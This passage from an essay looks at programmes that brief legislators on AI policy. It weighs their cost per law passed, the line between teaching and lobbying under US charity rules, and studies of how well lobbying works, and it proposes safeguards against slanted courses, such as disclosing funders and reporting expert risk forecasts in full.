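The bottom row is a guess, but it is probably closer to the truth for a bill that companies oppose. Zelizer warned that members are much better informed about contested issues, so their colleagues would influence them less.

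Gaining a co-sponsor also does not mean passing a law. If five extra co-sponsors raise a bill's chance of passing by two percentage points, the programme has spent $3 million for each law it causes. If the organisers instead spend $15,000 on preparing the committee chair alone, and this raises the chance by one point, each law costs $1.5 million. None of these probabilities comes from data, but an organiser who has to write them down will notice when she is paying to convince members whose votes will not matter.

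The trial would cost more than the programme. With 90% attendance, about 390 members would need a briefing, which would cost around $117,000, excluding analysis. One state's organisers have little reason to pay for that, but a foundation that funds similar programmes in 20 states has a reason to. The foundation should count decisions that move away from its preferred bill as well as those that move towards it.

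### Where teaching becomes lobbying

Following the advice to end with a concrete act raises legal and ethical problems. Under US tax rules, a charity is generally lobbying when it contacts a legislator about specific legislation and expresses a view on it, and charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying. The rules exempt technical advice that a committee has requested in writing, and analysis that sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. State lobbying laws differ, so an organiser should ask the legislature's ethics office before sending invitations.

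A lesson on how companies discover AI incidents is education, but it becomes lobbying if it ends by asking members to vote yes. An organiser who hands out one draft amendment, explains only its advantages and never asks for anything falls between the two. She may stay within the law, but she is steering members as surely as if she had asked for their votes.

The programme that Crowley and colleagues tested tries to avoid this by answering requests. *Helping Congress get the most from research* (2021) says the programme provides "evidence—not opinions". Its researchers learn the lobbying rules before they meet anyone, and they may help draft a bill if an office asks. In the reporting-bill plan, members write their own definition, and the legislature's lawyers turn it into an amendment, even if it would weaken the bill.

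There may be a practical reason for a programme to teach rather than lobby. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two states. One was the round in which Zelizer and the veterans' advocate gave members the same information. In the others, a college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent legislators research on higher-education funding, and the researchers counted tweets in support. The lobbyists' information did not increase support in any of the four experiments, and in the last one none of the 196 legislators tweeted in support.

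Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. That is plausible, and Scott and colleagues cite evidence that policymakers trust university research more than research from advocacy groups. But three of the four tests relied on written messages and counted an action legislators rarely take, so they are weak evidence of how legislators respond to a good lobbyist in a private meeting. An advocacy group can still teach well, but it should say at the start that it wants a particular law and let legislators hear from someone who doesn't.

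### Safeguards against a slanted course

Organisers should name every funder on the invitation, with the amount and any position the funder has taken on the bill. A member can then discount what she hears, as Ben did with the government scientist. Disclosure does not remove the slant from a programme, and it may make an organiser feel free to leave the slant in. The funder should have no say over the speakers, the material or the evaluation.

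Funders can influence how a course is evaluated as well as what it teaches. Several early studies that found a strong link between student ratings and learning came from researchers who worked for, or owned, companies that sold the rating forms. Many did not declare this. An AI company or safety group that teaches legislators should pay an outside evaluator to test the course, and agree in advance that the evaluator may publish whatever they find.

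A biased choice of subjects is harder to catch than a factual error, as the judges' economics course showed. Before the course, the organisers could give the timetable to one person who supports the bill and one who opposes it, and let each replace a tenth of it. They could also publish the slides and the time spent on each subject. Readers would soon notice if catastrophe got two hours and cost got five minutes, or the reverse.

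Teachers can mislead people by quoting only the survey numbers that fit their own views, even if those numbers are accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030. If progress is slow, the figure is 2%. Members should see both figures, along with how far individual experts' estimates are from the median.

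Decision-makers should also hear why the experts disagree. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others did not. A legislator can assess that argument more easily than an average forecast, because she knows something about how governments respond to disasters.

Summaries of expert opinion can be wrong even when nobody means to mislead. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute report that launched the same panel, originally contained such an error. Respondents had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, but the report presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected this after critics noticed. Organisers should keep a list of everyone they taught so that, if a number proves wrong or out of date, they can send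 a correction before the vote.
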